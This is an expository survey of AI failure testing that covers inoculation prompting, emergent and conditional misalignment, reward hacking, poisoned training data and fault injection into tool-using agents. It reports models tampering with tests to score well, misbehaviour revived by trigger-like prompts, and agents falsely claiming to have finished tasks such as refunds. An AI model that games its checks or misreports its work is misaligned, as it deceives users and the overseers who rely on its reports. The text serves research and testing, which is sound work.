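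A forum post, *Vaccination against ASI*, proposes engineering a survivable AI catastrophe so that governments take the danger seriously. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Yampolskiy's *Against Purposeful Artificial Intelligence Failures* opposes causing real accidents as warnings.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, argue that every security system eventually fails, and that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Anyone who releases a harmful AI on purpose relies on some safeguard to keep the accident small, and if every safeguard eventually fails, that one can too. Cappelen and colleagues use almost the same premise to argue against measures that delay failure, but it is at least as strong a reason not to cause a disaster deliberately.

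The 2016 paper also distinguishes narrow AI systems, built for a limited task, from superintelligent ones. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker consider a failure in a narrow system about as serious as a cybersecurity breach, where defenders aim to reduce the number of successful attacks. For a superintelligent system, the aim would have to be zero failures. A company could therefore accept a few failures in a booking agent without having to accept them in a far more powerful system.

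A planned accident and a contained test may look alike because somebody causes a failure on purpose in both, but only the planned accident needs to do harm to serve its purpose. An engineer who cuts off the travel agent's search tool wants to know what the agent does next, and dummy payments reveal this about as well as real ones. The engineer can therefore reduce the harm without losing much information. Someone who wants the accident to serve as a warning has a strong reason not to make it too small, because an accident that hurts nobody will not frighten anybody.

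Tests and released failures also differ in whom they affect. Those who run a test can limit it to accounts they control or customers who have agreed, and can stop it when something unexpected happens. People hurt by a released failure have not agreed to it, and the person who released it may be unable to stop it. One commenter on the forum post saw some merit in the idea if it could be simulated, but was unsure whether even a simulation could be contained. A simulated catastrophe would be a test, and its builders would need to contain it as they would any other dangerous experiment.

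It is also uncertain whether a warning would do any good. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the danger of human extinction from AI, argues that when a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Its example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. This was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases that the site links to psychosis and suicide. The site is making a case against AI development and may underrate what developers learn from such episodes. Still, if these harms did not lead to a full repair, there is little reason to expect that staging more harm would.

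### Asking a model to misbehave during training

Penalising visible misbehaviour can hide it instead of removing it. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent a bad habit from forming. Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on example prompts and responses. If the responses contain a bad habit along with a useful skill, the model tends to learn both. In inoculation prompting, developers leave the responses unchanged, but they add an instruction to the prompts telling the model to show the habit. They remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

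Two teams worked on the method separately and published their results in October 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave the simplest demonstration. They rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these examples. The model then used both Spanish and capitals, even in unrelated conversations. When the researchers trained it on the same answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added, and then removed the instruction, the model almost always replied in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals had the reverse effect. However, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitals less well, a problem the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B did not have.

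Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without a warning, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. They used three sets of training examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. All three produced some broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this broad misalignment in each case, but the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed.

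In *Inoculation Prompting*, the other team (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings with small open models. In each setting, the examples taught both something useful and something unwanted.

| Model and task | Unwanted habit in the examples | Effect of requesting the habit during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, writing Python functions | Hard-coding the answer to the one visible test | More correct solutions and less cheating; two of four instructions beat the model's score before training |
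| Llama 3 8B, scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for any review that mentions ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B, finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with whatever answer the user proposes | Most instructions asserting that the user was right reduced false agreement, usually at a small cost in accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B, writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting the other person | Four of five instructions lowered harassment scores more than a safety instruction added only after training |

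Both teams tested whether any added instruction would work. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant ones, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled an effective instruction but did not mention the bad habit, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. They suggest that the right instruction makes the bad responses less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that brought out more of the bad habit before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

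The medical name is misleading because a vaccine prompts the body to build a defence, while the instruction provides another explanation for the bad responses during training. The method also starts from bad examples already in the data. Both teams compared inoculated models mainly with models trained on the same bad examples without the instruction, and in the restaurant task the best instruction recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost to those examples. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on the tasks when they used the method on clean data, although one model became worse at following instructions in general. Developers can therefore use the method to limit the harm from bad examples, but these results give them no reason to add such examples.

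Several limits matter for anyone who wants to use the method:

- Developers have to know the bad habit in advance, because they must describe it.
- Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".
- In preliminary tests of two settings, the protection weakened with longer training.
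- Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave when someone asked them to.
- It can be hard to find a strong instruction for a model that already refuses harmful requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several inoculation instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour before training, possibly for this reason.

### What remains after inoculation

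Tan and colleagues noticed that inoculated models could still misbehave when a new system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, mentioned the security of the code they wrote. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this problem systematically by fine-tuning models with inoculation on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the system prompt resembled the one from training. Harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misbehaviour. Inoculation still reduced misbehaviour overall, but good answers to standard questions did not show that the misbehaviour was gone.

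AI companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can teach reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check code. Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in production training. They also cite the Anthropic study's finding that a model remained misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

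Dubiński and colleagues tried to get closer to Anthropic's setting by fine-tuning models on responses the models had produced themselves and, in a separate test, on responses that included written reasoning. Each change generally reduced the remaining misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. Both tests still used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so the size of the problem could be different in full reinforcement learning.

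Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly found the same weakness, though not always a large one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the experiment on obvious lies with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721. The original experiment had also found little misbehaviour for this model and dataset, and the repeat used a single training run and eight questions, so it is weak evidence about the cases where the original found more. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that marks the bad context with an invented word. Every cue resembling the training prompts raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the marker often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation, finding that the prompts that brought the behaviour back most strongly put the model in an internal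 state close to the one the inoculation instruction produces.

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed a little bad data into good data, which comes closest to exposing a model to small failures. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they changed "road" to "fishing" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip".

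In a second experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. Some misalignment remained when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. In a third experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but prompts that hinted at code still produced misaligned answers. These experiments measured the harm from a small amount of bad training data, and did not test whether it protects a model against a larger amount.

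## How faults are injected into an AI system

An engineer injecting a fault into an AI system has to choose where it enters, what it does and how long it lasts. In the travel agent, a fault could enter through the numbers that make up the model, the documents the agent consults, the connection to the company that hosts the model, a tool such as the flight search, or a message from another agent. Hardware faults are closest to a physical cause, but few affect the customer. Faults in tool calls are easy to cause and affect the customer far more often, so engineers often start with them.

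### Stored numbers and chips

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a chip stores as rows of bits. In the common 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent e, and 23 bits give a fraction f. The value is ±(1 + f) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷. For a weight of 0.5, f is 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping a single bit can do almost nothing or destroy the number:

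| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

A tester who flips random bits in a 32-bit floating-point number hits one of the 23 fraction bits 72% of the time and the top exponent bit only 3% of the time. Most runs therefore change very little, but a rare one ruins the calculation. The effect also depends on the number format. A flip can't make a weight stored as an 8-bit integer enormous, because eight bits can represent only a fixed set of 256 values.

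Chips can also corrupt a number while calculating with it. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used a tool called DriveFI to inject such errors into self-driving software. They flipped bits in the results of instructions on a graphics chip while it ran NVIDIA's driving system in a simulator. They did not flip bits in memory because they assumed error-correcting codes would repair them. In 2,400 runs, 1.9% of the faults silently corrupted a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. None of the silent errors made the car unsafe, because the system smooths its commands and recalculates them several times a second. The researchers expected backup systems to handle these software failures, but did not test this.

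According to *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), engineers commonly use low-level corruption to imitate transient faults. They imitate lasting programming mistakes by changing the source code, for example by deleting a function call.

### Data and retrieval

Before answering, many agents use retrieval, in which a search program picks passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the text the model processes. A tester can withhold the right passage, replace the current cancellation policy with last year's, or delete the sentence that says a fare is non-refundable. These faults are usually silent, so the tester needs to know the right answer to notice a wrong one.

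Testers can also corrupt the data that one part of a system passes to another. Jha and colleagues deleted obstacles and lane markings from the data that driving software uses to represent the road. Baidu's Apollo system was more vulnerable to this than NVIDIA's, which has a separate module that identifies drivable space and can detect a blocked road even when the obstacle has been deleted. The two systems drove through different scenes, though, which may explain part of the difference.

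Bad training examples, such as the poisonous recipes in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, are data faults too. They change the model itself, so their effects remain after the tester removes the examples.

### Model calls, tool calls and messages between agents

A tester can inject faults at the connections between programs without access to the model's weights. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present llmmas-otel, a tool that does this for groups of agents that work together. Developers mark the points in their existing program where a model, tool or agent communicates with another part. The tool then records each run as a trace, a structured log of every step, and can inject these faults at the marked points:

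| Connection | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Call to the model | Delay, timeout, network error, garbled output, or a refusal because of too many requests |
| Call to a tool | Delay, timeout, missing tool, garbled output |
| Message to another agent | Delay, loss, truncation |

Truncation can be the most dangerous fault in the table. If one agent writes "Book the hotel, but only once the flight is certain" and the message is cut off after "hotel", the receiving agent gets a clear instruction and no sign that a condition is missing.

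The researchers added one-second delays to ChatDev, a system in which several agents design, write and test a program together. They ran 30 tasks five times under each condition. Delaying one model call lengthened a run by 48 seconds on average, and delaying one message by 59 seconds. The medians were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs pulled the averages up. In a simple demonstration with two agents, the same delays added only about 1.1 and 1.3 seconds.

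Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay cascading through many later steps. But a one-second pause doesn't change the text the next model receives, and ChatDev's agents may need an extra round of corrections in any run. The researchers don't report how much the duration of fault-free runs of the same task varies, so some of the 48 seconds may be ordinary variation.

### Small tasks with broken tools

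Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* (2025) was an early experiment in injecting faults into tool calls. It wraps the function an agent uses to call a tool, so neither the agent nor the tool needs changing. Iannillo gave three OpenAI models five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and injected five faults. He ran each combination three times, for a total of 225 runs of up to 60 seconds each.

| Fault | Correct answers in 45 runs | Main other outcomes |
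|---|---|---|
| The tool refuses the call at once | 31 | 9 wrong answers, 5 error messages |
| The tool replies late | 45 | None |
| The tool never replies | 15 | 28 timeouts |
| The reply is obvious nonsense | 37 | 7 wrong answers |
| The reply is slightly wrong | 20 | 24 wrong answers |

These figures come from the study's table of outcomes, although its text gives 26 wrong answers for the last fault. On either count, the slightly wrong reply misled the models most often. They usually ignored obvious nonsense and worked out the answer themselves, but they passed on a plausible error more than half the time.

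The model o3 did best, with 79% of runs correct, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 55% for the smallest model. But Iannillo found that in every correct run with a tool that never replied, the model had not called the tool. A model that can split a bill without a calculator doesn't need to call one, so the experiment partly measured how easy the tasks were. The injected faults also lasted for the whole run, whereas he expected most real incidents to be brief.

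### MCP-Injector

The successor to ChaosLLM works at the level of MCP, so it can test any agent that follows the standard. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, call it MCP-Injector. It sits between the agent and the tool, behaving like a tool towards the agent and like an agent towards the tool. Each call goes through four steps:

1. Observe. The injector reads the tool's name and the inputs.
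2. Decide. It chooses whether to inject a fault and which one, depending on the fault mix, any fault already in progress, and a sequence of random numbers. If the tester fixes the starting point of that sequence, the same series of calls meets the same faults.
3. Act. It forwards the call and alters the reply, holds the reply back, or returns an error without contacting the tool.
4. Record. It logs what it did, so that the tester can later match each fault to the agent's response.

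There are six kinds of fault, which the researchers call operators. A seventh setting passes everything through unchanged.

| Operator | What it does | Share of the fault mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message in place of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words in the reply | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number in place of text | 4.0% |
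| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

The injector also controls how long a fault persists. A permanent fault affects every later call in the run, and a transient one affects a single call. An intermittent fault stays active for about four calls on average, but has at most a 10% chance of affecting each call.

To get a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. GPT-4o then classified the 57,240 discussion threads that remained after filtering. About three-quarters did not describe a failure. The researchers used the 13,824 threads with a clear failure type and persistence to set how often each fault appears in the mix. As a check, two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, and agreement was high.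 Permanent faults made up 91.3% of the mix, intermittent ones 8.0% and transient ones 0.75%.

The researchers then tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. They ran each model in three agent programs: one from the benchmark MCP-Bench, one built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and one built with LangChain. In each program, each model attempted each of 25 tasks nine times, three without the injector, three with the injector passing everything through unchanged and three with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another model scored every answer five times from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the median.

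The injector made no significant difference to the scores when it passed everything through. When it injected faults, the average score for task completion fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Monitoring only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage, because 88–97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and the agent program, compared with 95–100% without faults.

The drop understates the effect of a fault in one respect, because no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition. In those runs, either the agent called no tools or an intermittent fault never triggered. Without them, the drop is 67%.

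A good score could also be misleading. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory instead of calling the conversion tool, and received 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Plausible answers with little or no support from the tools appeared in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and in 21 of the 450 runs where the injector passed everything through unchanged, so faults were not the main cause.

### What the drop in score measures

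The fault mix in this experiment applied to all of a task's tools, so an agent that drew a permanent error on its first call received an error from every tool for the rest of the run, and switching tools could not help. Explicit permanent errors made up about two-thirds of the mix. The agent program from MCP-Bench switched tools after 68% of failed calls, while the other two stopped using tools and wrote an answer after 44–49% of them.

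With every tool broken, an agent can answer from memory or tell the user that it cannot complete the task. The scoring gave little credit for honesty. In one run, the agent explained that it could not reach the map search and offered to try another approach. It scored zero on every measure, although a travel company would much prefer that reply to an invented address. The 60% drop is therefore better evidence of how much the tasks depended on working tools than of whether the agents recovered well.

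The same problem affects the comparison between the two models. Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%). About half of that gap was also present without faults, and the rest could be chance. When the larger model finished a run, its answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26).

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that the larger of these two models did not tolerate faults better. The estimated difference in the share of the score retained was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a substantial advantage. The larger model also had little chance to show better recovery in runs where no tool worked. The experiment gives no reason to assume that a larger model will cope better, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

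LangChain's agent lost less of its score than the other two, and the researchers suggest that how an agent handles errors may matter more than the size of its model. But the agent from MCP-Bench made many more tool calls and met 8.6 faults per run on average, against 2.3 for LangChain's, so it is hard to tell whether it lost more because it handled errors worse or because it met more of them. The evidence against OpenAI's agent, which met only 1.8 faults per run, was weaker still. The researchers call the difference between agents suggestive.

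The study's fault mix also over-represents permanent faults, because people seldom report a bug that has gone away by the time they try again. The injector leaves out incomplete replies and changes in a tool's data format, although ReliabilityBench, another test suite from 2026, includes format changes. The study tested only two models, both from the same family and run on the same computer, and each of its 25 tasks used a single tool server.

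### Why it matters how long a fault lasts

Only nine of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector injected were transient or intermittent. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about retrying, the most common defence against a fault.

Suppose a task needs 20 tool calls, each call has an independent 5% chance of a fault, and any fault the agent doesn't overcome makes the task fail. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If faults are transient and the agent retries each failed call once, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.05², or 0.25%, per call. The chance that the task fails is then 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%.

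Retrying does nothing if the tool is permanently broken. It helps only a little if faults come in bursts and the retry usually falls within the same burst:

| Type of fault | Tasks that fail without retries | Tasks that fail with one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, with each attempt independent | 64% | 5% |
| Intermittent, with a 70% chance that the retry also fails | 64% | 51% |
| Permanent | 64% | 64% |

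Retries would look useless in a test with only permanent faults and like a nearly complete solution in one with only transient faults. Neither test would reveal an agent that keeps retrying a tool that has permanently failed. In the written reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the models never determined whether an error was permanent. They tended to attribute it to a mistake in their request, and either changed the request slightly or tried a similar tool. The longest series was 12 consecutive retries.

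The arithmetic also holds only if the agent notices the fault and a second attempt is harmless. The agent has no reason to retry after a silent fault. And if a hotel accepts a payment but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries may pay for the room twice.

Persistent faults were also more dangerous in the self-driving experiments. When Jha and colleagues corrupted a single random output of the driving software, the next calculation corrected it, much as a successful retry would. Holding the throttle at its maximum for 20 to 30 consecutive frames sometimes made the car unsafe because it no longer had time to brake.

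A company can learn more about brief faults from its own logs than from bug reports. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2020) did this for conventional software in *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls*. Their tool, PHOEBE, monitors a live program's requests to the operating system, records which ones fail and how often, and then injects the same errors more frequently. For example, it can raise an error's rate from one in a million requests to one in a hundred, so engineers don't have to wait months to see the result. If the rate fluctuates, PHOEBE uses the highest one observed. In tests on an email server and a file downloader, 84 million requests failed without any injection, far more than users could have reported. Developers of an AI agent could similarly log failed tool calls, though the logs would miss faults that raise no error.

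### Random injection and directed search

Even with a realistic list of faults, testers must choose which ones to combine and when to inject them. If each of 100 services can either work or fail, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Chaos Monkey picked its targets at random, which is simple and requires no theory of the system, but this rarely finds a failure that needs two or three particular faults at once. Experts can guess where the weak points are, but a large system needs a different expert for each part. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, argue for automating the choice.

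*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015) introduced a method that starts from a successful result, identifies which parts of the system produced it, and looks for faults that could have prevented it. Suppose the travel agent produces a list of flights using search service A. The tester breaks A, and the agent still succeeds by using service B and a currency converter, C. A failure now has to block both known routes, so the next experiments are to break A and B together, and A and C together. The tester can skip most of the eight possible combinations of working and broken services. There is no need to break B alone, for instance, because the agent is already known to succeed using A.

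The original tool, Molly, required programs written in a specialised language. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, adapted the method to Netflix's live service. They studied the request that loads the app and its first list of films. This request involves dozens of internal services and allows roughly 2¹⁰⁰ failure scenarios. In one early experiment they disabled a store of ready-made film lists, and Netflix rebuilt the list from other services without users seeing an error. The method added this route to its model and never again disabled that store alone.

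The method ran out of scenarios to test after just under 200 experiments. It had found 11 new critical failures that could stop people from watching, several of which needed a combination of faults. This is strong evidence that directed search finds weaknesses, although Alvaro and colleagues do not report whether repairing them made later outages rarer. Their search was also complete only for the routes and faults in the model. A service can fail by replying slowly as well as by not replying, and *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) points out that each additional type of fault enlarges the search.

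DriveFI applies a similar idea to a moving car, where the timing of a fault matters as much as its location. Jha and colleagues define the safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero. The search looks for faults that turn a positive margin into one of zero or less.

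In one example, a car is accelerating on a motorway when another vehicle moves into its lane, and the margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2. If a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car can no longer stop in time. The same fault a few seconds earlier might have done no harm.

To find such moments, the researchers first ran the simulator both normally and with random faults. They used the results to train a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each part of the driving system affects the others. For every frame of a recorded drive, the network predicts the car's speed and direction after each possible fault, and equations of motion give the new stopping distance. The simulator then needs to run only the faults predicted to be dangerous.

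A single driving scenario with 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault allows 98,400 faults, and simulating them all would have taken 615 days. DriveFI searched three scenarios in under four hours and picked out 561 faults. Simulating those took about 54 more hours and confirmed 460 as hazards, mostly collisions with a pedestrian. By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks had produced no hazards.

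The comparison isn't quite fair to random injection, because the bit flips in the graphics chip were all on NVIDIA's system, while the directed search was on Baidu's. A rough calculation still favours directed search by a wide margin. If the 460 hazards were the only ones among the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios, random injection would find one about every 640 attempts, or every four days at nine minutes per simulation.

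Unlike directed search, random injection can estimate how often a fault does harm. The faults that DriveFI selected caused a hazard 82% of the time, but only because its search was designed to find hazardous faults. To learn how a typical fault affects the system, an engineer needs a random sample of realistic faults. Random faults can also expose a weakness that the directed search cannot find because its model leaves out the relevant part of the system.

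Directed search is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a car in a simulator because a language model may take a different route each time it attempts a task. A fault planned for the seventh tool call might interrupt a hotel payment in one run and a weather query in the next. DriveFI avoided this problem because it could return to the same frame of the same drive. Netflix could not replay a request, so Alvaro and colleagues grouped requests that used the same set of services and treated them as repeats.

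A tester can avoid this by tying the fault to a situation instead of a call number. For the travel agent, the tester could make the flight search fail whenever the hotel payment has gone through but the flight is still uncertain. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool already supports simpler rules of this kind, such as injecting a fault only during the planning phase or only in messages from one particular agent to another.

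## How to design an experiment that can give an answer

If an engineer breaks the travel agent's flight search once and the agent then books the wrong hotel, the engineer learns very little, because the agent might have booked the wrong hotel anyway. To allow a comparison, engineers following *Principles of Chaos Engineering* define a steady state, predict that it will hold in both a control group and an experimental group, inject the fault into the experimental group only, and look for a difference.

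To test Netflix's bookmark service, Basiri and colleagues suggest splitting a small percentage of users into two groups, making bookmark requests fail for only one group, and comparing how many users in each start a video. That number changes slowly and predictably over the day, so a drop is easy to spot. An AI agent is harder to measure because it can do the same task differently each time and its wrong answers can look like normal service.

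### Choosing a steady state

ChaosEater, the tool that runs chaos experiments on cloud software, defines a steady state as a measured value plus a threshold, and writes a script to check the value against the threshold (*LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, 2025). For the travel agent, requiring that 95% of conversations end without an error message would be a poor choice, because agents often report success after failing.

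Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents from eight model families, 1,730 of which failed. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund that did not appear in the database. The share was similar for retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. A fault could therefore ruin many bookings without changing how many conversations end normally.

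The share of trips booked correctly is a better measure, but it also varies between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, settings and agent program, running each ten times on the same 500 coding tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The runs still varied when the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task.

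A three-point drop after a fault means little if it comes from comparing one run with the fault to one run without it. The steady state should be an average over several fault-free runs, along with a measure of how much they vary.

### Checking the booking or asking another model

The engineer also needs a way to decide whether each run succeeded. One option is a state check, a program that reads the result from the system the agent had to change. For a flight booking, it might look for a confirmed reservation under the right passenger's name. The alternative is a model judge, a second language model that receives the record of the run and returns a verdict.

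State checks are usually more accurate than model judges when a task leaves a clear trace. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The state check agreed with people on 113 tasks and the model judge on 95. The judges Advani tested were poor at telling false claims of success from real successes. Given one of each, the best judge would rate the false one as more likely to be a failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing words as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

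A judge can also repeat the agent's mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the two may agree because both relied on the same stale source. This is a serious problem when testing silent faults. If the injector supplies last week's price, a judge that receives only the record of the run has no current price to compare it with.

Errors in judging also distort the measured effect of a fault. If a judge accepts a share a of correct results and a share b of wrong ones, an agent with a true success rate of p gets a judged success rate of

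q = b + (a − b)p

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct results (a) and 30% of wrong ones (b), and a fault cuts the travel agent's true success rate from 90% to 60%. The judged rate falls from 88.5% to 69%, so the measured drop is 19.5 points instead of 30. But the fault may also make the agent's mistakes more plausible. If the judge accepts 60% of wrong results under the fault, the judged rate is 81%, and the measured drop is only 7.5 points.

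Li (2026) found in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that judges' error rates change between versions of an agent. The judges accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable agents. In a customer-service test, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a habit that did not affect the state check. Correcting the judges using their error rates on the previous version raised the error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of current results from both versions against reliable labels. This advice applies to comparing an agent before and after a repair, because the repaired agent is a new version.

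State checks also miss some failures, because an agent can reach the right result by the wrong procedure. When *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counted a success only if the agent had also followed the required procedure, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. State checks can also miss side effects, such as a customer paying twice for one confirmed reservation. To catch these, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) kept a record of completed actions on the target system, separate from the agent program's own log.

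For the travel agent, a state check should therefore cover bookings and payments, including duplicates. A model judge is useful for assessing what the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent was honest with the customer about the outage. People should check some of the judge's verdicts, both from runs with the fault and from runs without it.

### A prediction that can fail

A hypothesis needs to be specific enough to test, such as "If flight search fails on the first three calls after the hotel payment, the share of trips that end correctly will fall by less than 5 percentage points." "The agent copes with search outages" is too vague. The engineer also has to decide in advance what "correctly" means, which might include cancelling the hotel and telling the customer that flight search is down.

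Engineers who run chaos experiments usually hope to find that a fault makes no difference to the success rate, and small experiments rarely detect a difference. For example, if an agent succeeds in 38 of 40 runs without the fault and 36 of 40 with it, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise in the success rate of about 6 percentage points to a fall of about 16. The experiment would show that the fall is under 5 points only if the whole interval lay below 5.

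Rare disasters need more runs still. If no customer pays twice in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%.

It also helps to list the comparisons before running them. If an engineer tests 20 harmless faults at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look harmful. Xu specified 44 comparisons for each of two operating systems before the fault trials began, and separately reported a later set of trials designed after the first results were known.

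### Fixing the fault and making sure it happens

The engineer should choose the type, timing and duration of the fault in advance, because these choices can largely determine the score. The agents in *AgentCheck* (2026) passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned poor data. An engineer could report an overall score of about 88% for the same agents if nine-tenths of the faults were tool failures, or about 52% if nine-tenths were poor data.

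Setting a fault rate per call exposes longer tasks to more faults, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out. This alone may make a long task look more fragile than a short one.

The fault also has to reach the agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the injector starts a fault on 20% of calls by default. But in the published pseudocode, it then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent receives an error on about 2% of calls, and the test mostly measures how well the injector recovers.

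An agent may also never call the broken tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two of the four faults targeted tools that a correct solution would use, but they took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. The researchers excluded every trial in which the planned fault never occurred, which left 1,694 of 1,920. This is reasonable, but tasks on which agents skip the tool may be easier or harder than the rest, so an engineer who drops such a trial should also drop the matching fault-free trial.

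Finally, the record of each run should show what information the agent had. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that later tool calls may contradict a false reply in time, too late or not at all. An agent that repeats a false price when it has no other source makes a more forgivable mistake than one that ignores the correct price from a second tool.

### How many runs it takes

The engineer then runs the same tasks with and without the fault, keeping everything else the same and staying within agreed limits on harm. For each run with faults, for example, Iannillo and colleagues also ran the same task with MCP-Injector changing nothing. The model's responses can still differ between paired runs for reasons unrelated to the fault. Xu avoided this problem by recording 96 model responses in advance and replaying them in every condition. This tests the program around the model without interference from the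 model's variation, but it doesn't show how the model reacts to a fault.

With a live model, the number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 95% to 90%, and the engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If the two groups use separate tasks, each group needs

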